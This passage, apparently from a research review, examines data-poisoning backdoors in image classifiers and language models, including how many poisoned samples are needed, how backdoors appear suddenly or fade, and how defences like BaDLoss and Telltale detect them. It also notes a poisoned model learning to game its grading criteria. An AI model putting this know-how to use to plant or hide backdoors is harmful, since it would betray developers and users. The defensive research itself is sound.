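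The first network classified nearly all digits from 0 to 4 as 7 when they carried the patch, but it also classified 83.5% of them as 7 without it. It had learned the simplest rule that fitted the poisoned samples, "anything that looks like a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 is a 7", which hardly depended on the patch. Clean digits from 0 to 4 contradict that rule, so the patch becomes the better explanation for the label 7. Adding more correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which are consistent with the rule, lowered the success rate to 6.2%.

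The kind of clean data mattered for language models too. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German replies disappeared entirely. In another experiment, the poisoned samples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a particular system prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7% of answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned after training on the poison alone, compared with 15.7% when 80% of the data were clean examples of the same tasks and 6.0% when the clean data were maths problems.

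### A regression model of the effect

To explain these results, the researchers use ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The model can attribute the German habit either to the task of continuing number lists or to the name Michael. Let x be the share it attributes to the task and L the share it attributes to the name. With n poisoned and m clean samples, training minimises

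n · (1 − x − L)² + q · m · x² + d · x² + c · L²

The first term is the error on the poisoned samples, which always contain both the task and the name. The second is the error on the clean samples, which contain the task but neither the name nor the habit. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The last two terms are the penalties. The researchers assume that d is much smaller than c because the task makes up much more of each sample than a single name does, so a smaller weight on the task is enough.

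Setting both derivatives to zero gives

L = 1/(1 + c/n + c/(d + q · m))

Without clean data, the last term, c/d, is large, so L stays near zero no matter how much poison there is. The model links the habit to the task because that explanation has a low penalty, d. Clean data of the same kind raise that penalty to d + q · m, and the model then links the habit to the name instead.

The researchers chose d = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. The table compares the resulting L, calculated with q = 1, to the share of German answers to Michael at the end of training. For the run with 100,000 poisoned lists, the table instead gives the highest share reached at any point in training.

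| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | L from the formula | German answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 | at most 4% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0.21 | 0% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 | 72% |

L measures the strength of the link to the name, not the rate of German answers, so the two columns need not match. The order L gives is mostly right, and the jump between 400 and 500 lists would make sense if the answers switch language once the link passes a threshold.

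Measurements inside the model also support this explanation. The researchers found the direction in which the model's internal activity moves when a system prompt asks for German. Training on poison alone shifted the activity in that direction by 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names, which was too little to change the answers. After training on the mixture, the shift for Michael was 600 units. The student trained on poison alone had therefore learned something from it, but what it learned was only weakly tied to the name.

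Some results do not fit the regression model. A different student, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists, whereas the formula predicts that L stays near zero however large n becomes. Students trained with plain gradient descent never answered in German, so the optimiser matters too. The formula also describes only a finished model, so it cannot predict the step at which the backdoor appears.

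### Reconciling the two results

The regression formula can fit both the finding that clean data can create a backdoor and the finding that the amount of clean data barely matters, although the two seem to contradict each other. When the amount of clean data of the right kind is much larger than c, the last term almost vanishes and L approaches 1/(1 + c/n), which depends only on the number of poisoned samples. With 5,000 poisoned lists, going from 100,000 to a million clean ones would raise L only from 0.760 to 0.768.

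Pre-training probably operates in that range. The model learns from billions of tokens of ordinary text how documents continue without the trigger. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues also provide a contrast themselves, because each has normal text before the trigger. Their Llama experiments included one harmful question with a refusal for every poisoned sample, and the clean data they varied were harmless instructions. The contrasting data therefore increased with the poisoned data, while the added clean data had little effect on whether the model learned to respond to the trigger or to the harmful question. In the Pythia checkpoint test, the backdoor formed even though the batches contained no clean samples. The poisoned samples were in English up to the trigger, which may have supplied the contrast.

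The two studies differ more on how often batches need to contain poisoned samples. In the number-list experiments with 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced no backdoor, although these runs took more steps than those with larger batches. The backdoor began to appear with batches of 128 and 256, which contained roughly one poisoned list on average. Adding more clean data to the 500 poisoned lists lowered the success rate again. In pre-training, 250 poisoned documents were enough to produce a backdoor, even though the great majority of batches must have contained none.

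One likely reason is that each poisoned document gives a stronger training signal than each number list. Random tokens after a trigger are almost impossible to predict, so hundreds of tokens in each poisoned document start with a residual near one. The number lists come from a copy of the student, so the student already assigns them fairly high probability. Each list therefore shifts the student only slightly towards German, and the noise in a small batch could hide that effect. The experiments also differ in training method. *Homeopathic Learning* mostly trained small add-on modules called LoRA adapters instead of all the weights, and it did not test pre-training.

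### Damage to the clean task follows the rate

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* asks how poisoning affects a language model's ordinary performance, without any backdoor. The researchers corrupted a fraction ρ of the pre-training tokens and compared each model with a clean model of the same size at the same point in training. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law:

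perplexity(poisoned)/perplexity(clean) − 1 ≈ C · ρ^k

If the exponent k is 1, doubling the poisoning rate doubles the damage, and if k is 2, the damage quadruples. The measured k was not a whole number. Both k and C drifted during training of a model with 774 million parameters, and both were larger for larger models at comparable stages. A given poisoning rate therefore does not do a fixed amount of damage, even to one model.

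This is puzzling because a smooth model trained to its optimum should give k = 2. A small amount of poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ρ, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance. To explain other exponents, the researchers consider how far training has got in each direction of parameter space. If the loss has curvature λ in some direction, a constant push for a time T moves the parameters in proportion to

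(1 − e^(−λ·T))/λ

The trigger weight in the two-weight example follows the same formula, with λ = p · a². The parameters settle quickly in steep directions, where λ · T is large, but keep moving in flat ones. A longer run reaches flatter directions, where even a little poison can move the parameters far. The total influence of the poison then grows as T^γ, while the part of the clean task the model hasn't yet learned shrinks as T^(−β).

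For larger models, the researchers expect two effects to dominate the damage. One comes from the interaction of the poison with the unfinished clean task and is proportional to ρ · T^(γ−β), and the other comes from the poison alone and is proportional to ρ² · T^(2γ). They are equal at a time that grows as ρ falls, and at that time the exponent is

k = 2β/(β + γ)

This lies between 1 and 2 because β is larger than γ in the theory. Early in training, the first effect dominates and k is close to 1, so the theory also accounts for the drift.

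The argument assumes that the loss is approximately quadratic around a late checkpoint and that very flat directions are common enough to follow a power law. The researchers found numerical support for the second assumption in one model with 168 million parameters. They also assume that real training runs last until about the time when the two effects are equal, which they could not check. They therefore measured the power law in ρ but derived the growth of poison influence with training time from the theory.

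The poisoning rate matters here because random corruption competes with clean text over the same predictions, so its share of the data determines the outcome. The rate hardly matters for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, since a trigger occurs in almost no clean text and meets little competition. A backdoor can therefore be strong even when the poisoning rate is far too low to affect clean perplexity. On seven standard benchmarks, one of the poisoned Pythia models scored within a percentage point of the original.

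### A sudden start in teacher-to-student training

A backdoor can have no visible effect for a long time while training steadily strengthens it. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and shifts its probabilities for each next token towards those of a teacher model. The models answered questions about images or described them, and the teacher had a backdoor that made it refuse whenever an image contained a trigger. The student's training data included some triggered images but no refusals written by the teacher.

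The table shows the results for one pair, a Qwen2.5-VL teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion, after 400 steps.

| Training images with the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| up to 7.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 72.8% |
| 12.5% | 98.6% |

All six pairs of models had a threshold like this, though its position varied. For a pair of 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the average at 7.5% was 66.5%, with a standard deviation of 57.6 points over three runs. Two runs near 100% and one near zero would give almost exactly these numbers, so probably none of the runs was close to the average.

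Attack success followed a similar curve over time. With 15% of the images triggered, the attack success rate for the 3-billion-parameter student was low early on and approached 100% within 300 steps, or about 720 triggered images at 16 images per step. At 400 steps, the poisoning rates in the table correspond to 480, 640 and 800 triggered images. The thresholds in poisoning rate and time may therefore both reflect a single threshold in the number of triggered samples, as in the pre-training experiments, but these few points are not enough to establish that.

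Fu and colleagues attribute the delay to a feedback loop. At first the student almost never refuses, so the teacher's preference for refusing rarely has much effect on its answers. Each update still makes refusals slightly more likely. Once the student starts to refuse, the teacher reinforces those refusals directly, and the student refuses more often.

The loss function contributes to this. In ordinary supervised training, the residual pushes the model hardest towards an unlikely label at the start. On-policy distillation weights each token by the student's probability for it, so the push towards an unlikely refusal starts small and is larger later, which resembles the accelerating growth in Li and Liu's network. Ordinary distillation, in which the student imitates the teacher's written answers, transferred the backdoor more gradually.

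A test in the first hundred steps could therefore miss a backdoor that is almost certain to appear later. The usual tests on clean images would not reveal it either, since the students rarely refused these images and described them about as well as before.

### How backdoors fade under clean training

How a backdoor decays after the last poisoned sample depends on what the model trains on next. Souly and colleagues continued training several poisoned Pythia models on at least 1,700 batches of ordinary text. Attack success rates started near 100% and declined slowly in all of them. In one model, which had trained on only five fully poisoned batches near the end of pre-training, the decline was roughly logarithmic. Under a logarithmic decline, if the rate falls ten percentage points between steps 10 and 100, it falls another ten between steps 100 and 1,000.

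How the model learned the backdoor affected how long it lasted. One mixture of clean and poisoned batches produced a backdoor that at first faded faster than one from another mixture but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The attack success rate when poisoning stops is therefore not enough to predict how well a backdoor will persist. Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which features make a backdoor last.

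Clean training also made the remaining backdoor more specific to its exact trigger. Right after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes switched the model to German as well. The response to these similar phrases disappeared quickly, while the response to the exact trigger declined much more slowly. A defender who tests with approximate triggers would therefore find less and less evidence of the backdoor, even though most of it is still there.

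Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) built a theory around this decay in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*. In their setting, a model's owner assigns each training step to one of many outside trainers, some of them malicious. They describe decay by the proportion of attack success lost with each honest step, and define the absorption lifespan as the number of consecutive honest steps before the success rate falls below a chosen threshold. If each step removed a constant 0.1% of the remaining success rate, the rate would halve about every 693 steps. A logarithmic decline like the one in Pythia eventually becomes much slower than that, so an estimate based on the first few hundred steps could greatly understate the lifespan.

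Their model is a Markov chain, which moves between a fixed set of states with given probabilities. It covers two extremes, in which clean training steps either preserve progress toward a backdoor or erase it. Suppose a backdoor takes five poisoned steps to learn and one step in ten is poisoned. Learning it takes 50 steps on average if progress is kept, and about 111,000 if every clean step erases it. The pre-training results look much more like the first case, because a few hundred poisoned documents still produced a backdoor despite the long stretches of clean text between them.

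In the chain, a backdoor counts as gone once its success rate falls below the threshold, but low attack success does not prove that the weights have returned to their earlier state. Seddik and colleagues tested the decay as part of a defence in which the owner also verifies 10% of the steps, so the strong suppression they report is not a measure of natural decay alone.

Fine-tuning can remove backdoors much more thoroughly than further pre-training did. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned samples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 harmless examples then cut the attack success rate to nearly zero, regardless of how many poisoned samples the model had seen. Training on examples that directly contradict the backdoor behaviour works faster. After 100 examples of German questions answered in English, a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo switched to German on fewer than 30% of triggered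 questions. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the rate close to zero.

None of those examples had to contain the trigger. They discouraged German answers in general, which trained the model against the behaviour without directly contradicting its link to the trigger. This helps only if the defender knows what the backdoor does. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether backdoors survive a developer's ordinary safety training. In one, backdoors survived better in larger models. In another, a backdoor that produces gibberish, planted during pre-training, survived, but backdoors that bypass safety training mostly did not.

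A backdoor can disappear even while the poisoned samples remain in the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* trained all the weights of nine Gemma students on equal numbers of poisoned and clean lists, and all nine learned to answer Michael in German within the first few epochs. In six of them, the German answers stopped completely between epochs 7 and 16 and did not return. Nine other students, with only adapters trained on the same data, kept the backdoor for all 20 epochs. The two groups also had different learning rates, so the number of trainable weights may not be the cause. Further training on the poisoned lists did not restore the backdoor in the six students that lost it, perhaps because they had found another way to fit those lists.

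## Defences that rely on the difference in learning

A developer can't count on a backdoor fading by itself, so several groups have used the way networks learn poisoned samples to find those samples or cancel their effect. Each of these defences also tests a claim about learning. For example, if poisoned samples have the lowest loss early in training, acting on the samples with the lowest early loss should stop the attack and barely reduce clean accuracy. Such a test provides stronger evidence than a loss curve because the experimenter intervenes and observes the result. The evidence is still indirect, since most defences have several parts, any of which could explain a success or failure.

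### Unlearning the samples with the lowest loss

Li and colleagues built Anti-Backdoor Learning on their claim that networks fit backdoor samples first. They argue that deleting the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs would not work, because some poisoned images still have a high loss then and several attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Their method instead changes the training to keep poisoned and clean images apart, then uses the few poisoned images it identifies to cancel the effect of the rest.

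For the first 20 epochs, the method replaces the loss ℓ on each image with

sign(ℓ − 0.5) · ℓ

Training works as usual while the loss is above 0.5, but below that the update changes sign and pushes the loss back up. This holds the loss of clean images near 0.5, where the network gives their label a probability of about 61%, while the loss of poisoned images falls far lower.

Li and colleagues attribute this to how fast the loss on poisoned images falls. The residual probably also helps. It is 0.39 at a loss of 0.5 but only 0.01 at a loss of 0.01, so the upward push on the loss is about 40 times weaker at the lower value. An image whose loss falls fast enough can therefore pass the threshold and stay below it.

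After epoch 20, the method isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss, or 500 in CIFAR-10. With BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate, all 500 were poisoned, compared with 26% after normal training. The network then trains normally on all the data for 60 epochs to recover its clean accuracy. In the last 20 epochs, training minimises

average loss on the other images − average loss on the isolated images

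so the network unlearns the isolated images while it continues to fit the rest.

On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7%. Average clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%, possibly because the defended networks were trained with data augmentation during the middle 60 epochs.

The unlearning step matters as much as the isolation. Li and colleagues tried ten other ways of using the same 500 images, such as shuffling their labels or retraining from scratch without them. All ten left the BadNets backdoor working on at least 99.9% of triggered images, because 4,500 poisoned images were still in the data. The defence therefore depends on some poisoned samples having the lowest loss, and on unlearning a tenth of the poisoned samples being enough to cancel the effect of the rest. The effect of unlearning so few is good evidence that the network learned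 a shared rule. If it had memorised each picture separately, unlearning 500 of them should have had little effect on new images with the patch.

The results for individual attacks fit the claim about speed less well. Li and colleagues say that stronger attacks are easier to detect or disrupt. But the three attacks their network had fitted most slowly (SIG, LBA and feature collision) all fell below 0.1% success, while Blend and Dynamic, which it had fitted within two epochs, still worked on 16% and 18% of images. They suspect that blended patterns are hard to unlearn because they resemble natural backgrounds. That can't be the full explanation, because SIG's stripes also cover the whole image. Once the isolated set is pure enough, the outcome may depend more on how well unlearning spreads from one poisoned sample to another than on how early the network learned them.

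The defence also weakens when 500 images have to represent a very large group. With half of the dataset poisoned, the Blend and Dynamic attacks still worked on 26% to 27% of images after the defence. With 70% poisoned, they worked on 62% and 69%, while BadNets stayed at 5%.

### Attacks that the network does not learn first

Alex and colleagues tested a modified version of Anti-Backdoor Learning on weaker attacks, most of which altered 1% of CIFAR-10. They found the unlearning step unstable, so they instead removed the 15% of images with the lowest loss after a first training phase and retrained from scratch. When they tested one attack at a time, the attacks' average success rate was 81.3%, compared with 79.2% without any defence.

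If those poisoned images had had the lowest losses, removing 15% of the dataset would have been more than enough to catch them all. But retraining is a harsher test than unlearning, because a few dozen missed images can sometimes restore a backdoor. The failure therefore shows that low loss did not identify enough of the poisoned images, though the network may still have learned most of them quickly.

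In a second, more informative experiment, Alex and colleagues put all seven attacks into the same dataset, poisoning about 8% of the images, and recorded the loss for each attack. The table gives the success rates for four of the attacks. BaDLoss is Alex and colleagues' own defence.

| Attack | Poisoned loss compared with clean loss | No defence | Lowest-loss 15% removed | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
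| Single pixel | higher | 35.0% | 71.3% | 0.9% |
| Patch | similar | 91.6% | 94.0% | 1.7% |
| Narcissus | higher at first, then lower | 99.9% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Frequency pattern | higher at first, then lower | 100.0% | 14.9% | 1.4% |

Removing low-loss images stopped the two attacks in the table whose loss ended up below the clean loss, but not the other two. Since all four attacks were in the same training run, differences in network or training recipe can't explain the different results. This is fairly direct evidence that low loss is a usable sign of poison for only some attacks. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that poisoned samples are typically learned early when triggers are large and poisoning rates are high, but not when attacks are weak.

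A backdoor attack can also work better when the training data contains other attacks. On the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, a single-pixel trigger worked on 1% of images when it was the only attack, and on 93% when the other attacks were present. Alex and colleagues suggest that a patch attack in the same corner led the network to use that part of the image, although the two triggers had different target classes.

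### Unusual trajectories in either direction

Alex and colleagues designed BaDLoss to catch samples that the network learns either unusually fast or unusually slowly. It works as follows on CIFAR-10:

1. The defender includes 250 images known to be clean in the training set.
2. A network trains for 30 epochs without augmentation, and the defender records every image's loss after each epoch. Epochs in which the average loss suddenly spikes don't count.
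3. For each image, the defender finds the 50 trusted images with the closest loss trajectories and averages the distances to them on a logarithmic scale.
4. The defender discards the 40% of images with the largest average distance and trains a new network on the rest for 100 epochs.

With seven simultaneous attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 7.98% after BaDLoss, compared with 63.44% across eight other defences. The 2024 preprint by Alex and colleagues gives 64.48% for the other defences, which matches its results only if one counts the undefended network as a defence. Causal Backdoor Defense reduced the attack success rate to 15% but lowered clean accuracy to 71%, while BaDLoss lowered clean accuracy from 91.8% to 88.4%.

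The share of discarded images strongly affects the result, as Alex and colleagues found when they varied it:

| Images discarded | Average attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| 10% | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 20% | 60.2% | 91.0% |
| 30% | 33.3% | 89.9% |
| 40% | 11.4% | 88.4% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 85.8% |

The result for discarding 40% of the images differs from the main result, mostly because the blended-noise backdoor worked on 29.7% of images in this experiment and 6.2% in the main one. Discarding 10% removed more images than the attackers had poisoned, yet it did not lower the average success rate. At 40%, the defender discards 20,000 images, of which at least 16,000 are clean. An unusual trajectory is therefore a weak sign of poison, and the defence compensates by discarding a lot of data.

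Discarding 40% of the data at random would also remove about 40% of the poisoned images, but this probably doesn't explain the result. About 300 poisoned images would remain for most of the attacks, and Li and colleagues found that four of six attacks on CIFAR-10 worked nearly every time with 250. On GTSRB, BaDLoss also discarded 95.1% of the poisoned images, a far larger share than it discarded of the whole dataset.

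In the same GTSRB experiment, BaDLoss discarded 25.5% of the clean images in the largest tenth of the classes but 52.5% in the smallest tenth. Alex and colleagues had expected this, because small classes have more erratic loss trajectories. A detector that flags anything unusual can't easily distinguish a rare traffic sign from a poisoned one.

Alex and colleagues chose the 40% threshold after seeing the CIFAR-10 results, then used it unchanged on other datasets, so those are the fairer tests. With several attacks at once, the average attack success rate on GTSRB was 10.3% with BaDLoss and 74.8% with the other defences. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the rates were 19.2% and 41.7%. On the full ImageNet, where only 0.28% of the images were poisoned, BaDLoss lowered the rate from 88.6% to 15.6% and reduced clean accuracy by 3.5 percentage points.

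BaDLoss was not always the best defence against a single attack. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the average attack success rate to 4.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.1%. On GTSRB, the average attack success rate was still 32.7%, compared with 9.7% for Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers from a finished network and needs no record of training.

### Fluctuations after convergence

Gao and colleagues use losses from the end of training instead of the beginning. Their detector, Telltale, trains a network normally and discards the losses recorded before the loss on validation images levels off. In a 120-epoch run with BadNets, it kept only the losses from epoch 93 onwards, and in a 400-epoch run with Narcissus, only those from epoch 378.

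The second step compresses each shortened trajectory with an autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise its input in fewer numbers and then rebuild the input from them. The compression is meant to remove noise. A Fourier transform then expresses the compressed sequence as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its size) and a phase (its position).

Finally, a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups samples that have enough close neighbours and sets the others aside as outliers. It does not require the number of groups in advance, which matters because a clean dataset should form only one. When Gao and colleagues instead used the k-means algorithm, set to form two groups, it flagged 51% of a clean dataset as poisoned.

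| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Poisoned images detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| Blend | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| WaNet | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| ISSBA (a faint pattern that differs between images) | 97.20% | 0.23% |
| Partial backdoor with a white square | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| Narcissus | 96.00% | 0.61% |

In their summary, Gao and colleagues report that Telltale detects at least 95.52% of poisoned samples and wrongly flags at most 0.61% of clean ones, but some of their own experiments gave worse results. Telltale detected 94.65% of the poisoned recordings in a dataset of spoken digits. It also flagged 1.24% of the images in an unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and 1.97% of the clean images under an attack designed to avoid detection.

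A low false-alarm rate can still mean many false alarms when poison is rare. In the Narcissus experiment, Telltale found 24 of the 25 poisoned images but also flagged about 300 clean ones. These false alarms hardly matter to someone who only wants a safe training set, but they matter much more to someone who wants to know which contributor supplied the poison.

The separation between poisoned and clean samples depends heavily on how the trajectories are processed. Without the autoencoder and the Fourier transform, detection fell to 68.5% and false alarms rose to 47.1%. With the autoencoder but no Fourier transform, detection was 83.3% and false alarms were 40.1%. The Fourier transform changes which trajectories count as close to each other, especially once the method uses amplitude and phase as separate values, but it can't add information about the samples because it only rewrites the same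 numbers in another form. The clustering also uses a fixed radius, so part of the drop could come from a radius that no longer suited the data, unless Gao and colleagues adjusted it for each test.

Telltale's success is therefore good evidence that the losses of poisoned and clean samples differ after convergence, but it does not show why. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to the network learning two separate tasks. One possible mechanism is that small changes to the weights that detect the trigger move the losses of all poisoned samples together, while each clean image depends on a different mix of features. Measuring how strongly the losses of poisoned samples correlate with one another late in training would test this.

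### Poisoned samples that look clean to the detector

Telltale missed 67 WaNet images and 14 ISSBA images. The trained network did not assign the attacker's label to 40 of the missed WaNet images and 9 of the missed ISSBA images. Gao and colleagues conclude that the missed samples have no backdoor effect, behave like benign samples and need not count as poisoned.

This is plausible for most of the missed samples, but the network had learned the attacker's label on the other 27 and 5. The criterion is also questionable, because a poisoned image that the network has not fitted still has a large residual. Its contribution to the backdoor depends on whether its gradient also helps on new images with the trigger, which can't be determined from the image's predicted class.

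In both experiments, the network misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale flagged. Telltale can therefore flag a clean image that the network misclassifies but miss a poisoned image that it also misclassifies. A high final loss can't explain both results, so something else about the trajectories must separate the two groups.

The 67 missed WaNet images are probably harmless. Gao and colleagues had raised the poisoning rate to 5% because WaNet did not work well at 1%, or 500 images, so 67 are unlikely to create a backdoor. The same reasoning would not be safe for Narcissus, which works with 25 images. Retraining on the cleaned dataset and measuring the attack success rate would test directly whether a backdoor remains, but Gao and colleagues evaluate Telltale by detection and false alarms instead.

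### Dropping images with isolated gradients

Targeted poisoning has no trigger that links the samples, so a defence against it needs a different sign. Yang and colleagues use their finding that the effective images end up with gradients unlike those of the rest of their class. Their filter, EPIC, first trains a network normally for 10 to 30 epochs. Then, at regular intervals, it does the following within each class:

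1. It computes each image's gradient with respect to the input of the last layer, which is much cheaper than the full gradient.
2. It selects a set of medoids, which are real images chosen so that every image in the class has a similar gradient to at least one of them. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data.
3. It assigns every image to the nearest medoid and drops each medoid to which no other image belongs.

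Training continues on the remaining images, and the filter repeats these steps because the gradients keep changing. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. In fine-tuning, the victim continues to train all the layers of an existing network, while in transfer learning the victim trains only the last one.

| Attack | Training | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, filtered | Change in clean accuracy |
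|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | from scratch | 45% | 1% | −4.7 points |
| Sleeper Agent (a backdoor) | from scratch | 78.5% | 11.6% | −6.1 points |
| Bullseye Polytope | transfer learning | 86% | 1% | +0.1 points |
| Bullseye Polytope | fine-tuning | 80% | 0% | +0.1 points |
| Feature collision | transfer learning | 40% | 0% | +0.1 points |

The transfer-learning and fine-tuning results are the strongest, because the attacks stopped working and accuracy did not fall. In training from scratch, the filter evidently dropped many useful clean images as well. When medoids made up 10% of the data, accuracy fell by 2.5 points and gradient matching succeeded 2.3% of the time. At 30%, accuracy fell by 7.9 points and the attack succeeded 0.7% of the time.

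Yang and colleagues found that dropping high-loss images mostly removes clean ones, which suggests that isolation in gradient space identifies the effective poisoned images better than general difficulty does. The result for Sleeper Agent is consistent with this, though it is only one case. Sleeper Agent's altered images all support the same hidden trigger, so some of their gradients may be similar enough to form groups. A filter that drops isolated images should work poorly against an ordinary patch backdoor, whose samples have much more in common.

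Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the filter can disturb training. Let ρ be the largest change in the gradient's length caused by dropping images, G the largest gradient, η the learning rate and μ a constant for which half the squared gradient is always at least μ times the loss. After t steps, the training loss is at most

(1 − ημ)^t · starting loss + (2ρG − ρ²)/(2μ)

The first term shrinks towards zero, and the second, which comes from dropping images, is small when ρ is small. The theorem concerns the training loss and does not guarantee test accuracy or the removal of the attack.

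Without a defence, gradient matching succeeded 25% of the time after 40 epochs and 45% after 200. This fits the gradual build-up in the MetaPoison experiments, but the two training schedules also lowered the learning rate at different epochs, so training length may not explain the whole difference. A defence tested only on short runs may look better than it would in ordinary use.

### How much a successful defence proves

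Defences based on opposite assumptions about loss can both succeed. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* describes one group of methods that, like Anti-Backdoor Learning, treats the samples with the lowest loss as suspect, and another that treats low-loss samples as clean and high-loss samples as suspect. The second group limits how much the network learns from labels. This presumably delays the link between the trigger and the false label, so an image of a horse with the trigger patch and the label "bird" keeps a high loss. Both assumptions can hold because the order of learning depends on the training method as well as on the poison.

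CT, a detector that Gao and colleagues compared with Telltale, also changes the training to separate poisoned and clean samples. It trains the network on the suspicious data together with trusted images that have random labels, which keeps the network from learning the clean task. The network should still be able to fit the poisoned samples. CT detected 96.8% of the poisoned images for a partial backdoor, but only 12% for Narcissus. If the Narcissus trigger resembles real features of the target class, disrupting the clean task would disrupt the backdoor too.

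More recent defences use the ease of learning a backdoor differently. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) train a reference model to recognise poisoned samples, whereas several earlier methods trained one to recognise clean samples. They argue that recognising poisoned samples is significantly easier to learn, and report near-perfect removal of backdoors across several attacks, datasets and architectures. These results support their claim about relative difficulty more than any claim about loss early in training, because a model can learn a rule easily once it concentrates on the right samples and still learn it late in an ordinary run.

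Zhu and colleagues use a decoy shortcut meant to absorb the backdoor before the main network learns it. The shortcut did so faster and more completely as the poisoning rate rose, as one would expect if higher rates make a trigger easier to learn. At a rate of 1%, clean accuracy was somewhat lower for BadNets and Blend, perhaps because a shortcut with fewer poisoned samples to learn from absorbs part of the clean task.

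A defence can also remove a backdoor for reasons unrelated to how the network learned it. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) use a trained network and a small clean dataset. For each class, they compute the smallest shift in the last hidden layer that would move every clean image into that class. An unusually small shift suggests that the class is the attacker's target, and they then fine-tune the network to ignore that shift. Because this method removes backdoors without using loss trajectories, low attack success after a defence is not in itself evidence about learning speed. Comparisons that change only how the defender selects samples provide better evidence, such as the low-loss removal that stopped Narcissus but not the single-pixel attack.

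### Requirements and the cost on clean data

| Defence | Trusted clean data | Training needed | Use of class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | none | one run of 100 epochs | unlearning relies on a single target class |
| BaDLoss | 250 images | 30 epochs, then full retraining | needs only a loss for each sample |
| Telltale | none | a full run past convergence, then retraining | needs only a loss for each sample |
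| EPIC | none | one run with regular filtering | compares gradients within each class |

Because Telltale needs only losses, it also works for tasks without classes. Gao and colleagues tested it on a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph and had been poisoned to answer 50 when the photograph contained a white square. Telltale detected every poisoned photograph and flagged 0.04% of the clean ones. However, it requires a long training run because it can't detect anything until the network has converged. EPIC needs no second run, but its filter slows training. With the smallest set of medoids, 200 epochs took 110 minutes, compared with 78 without the filter.

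Most datasets a defender checks will contain no poison, so the harm a defence does to clean data matters a great deal. Anti-Backdoor Learning always isolates and unlearns 1% of the training data, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on clean CIFAR-10, 1.5 on GTSRB and 1.6 on the ImageNet subset. BaDLoss always discards a fixed share, so at the standard setting a clean dataset would lose 40% of its images. Telltale can in principle flag nothing, but it flagged 1.24% of clean CIFAR-10, or about 620 images. In the same test, CT flagged 6.6% and ASSET, another detector that needs trusted data, flagged 37%.
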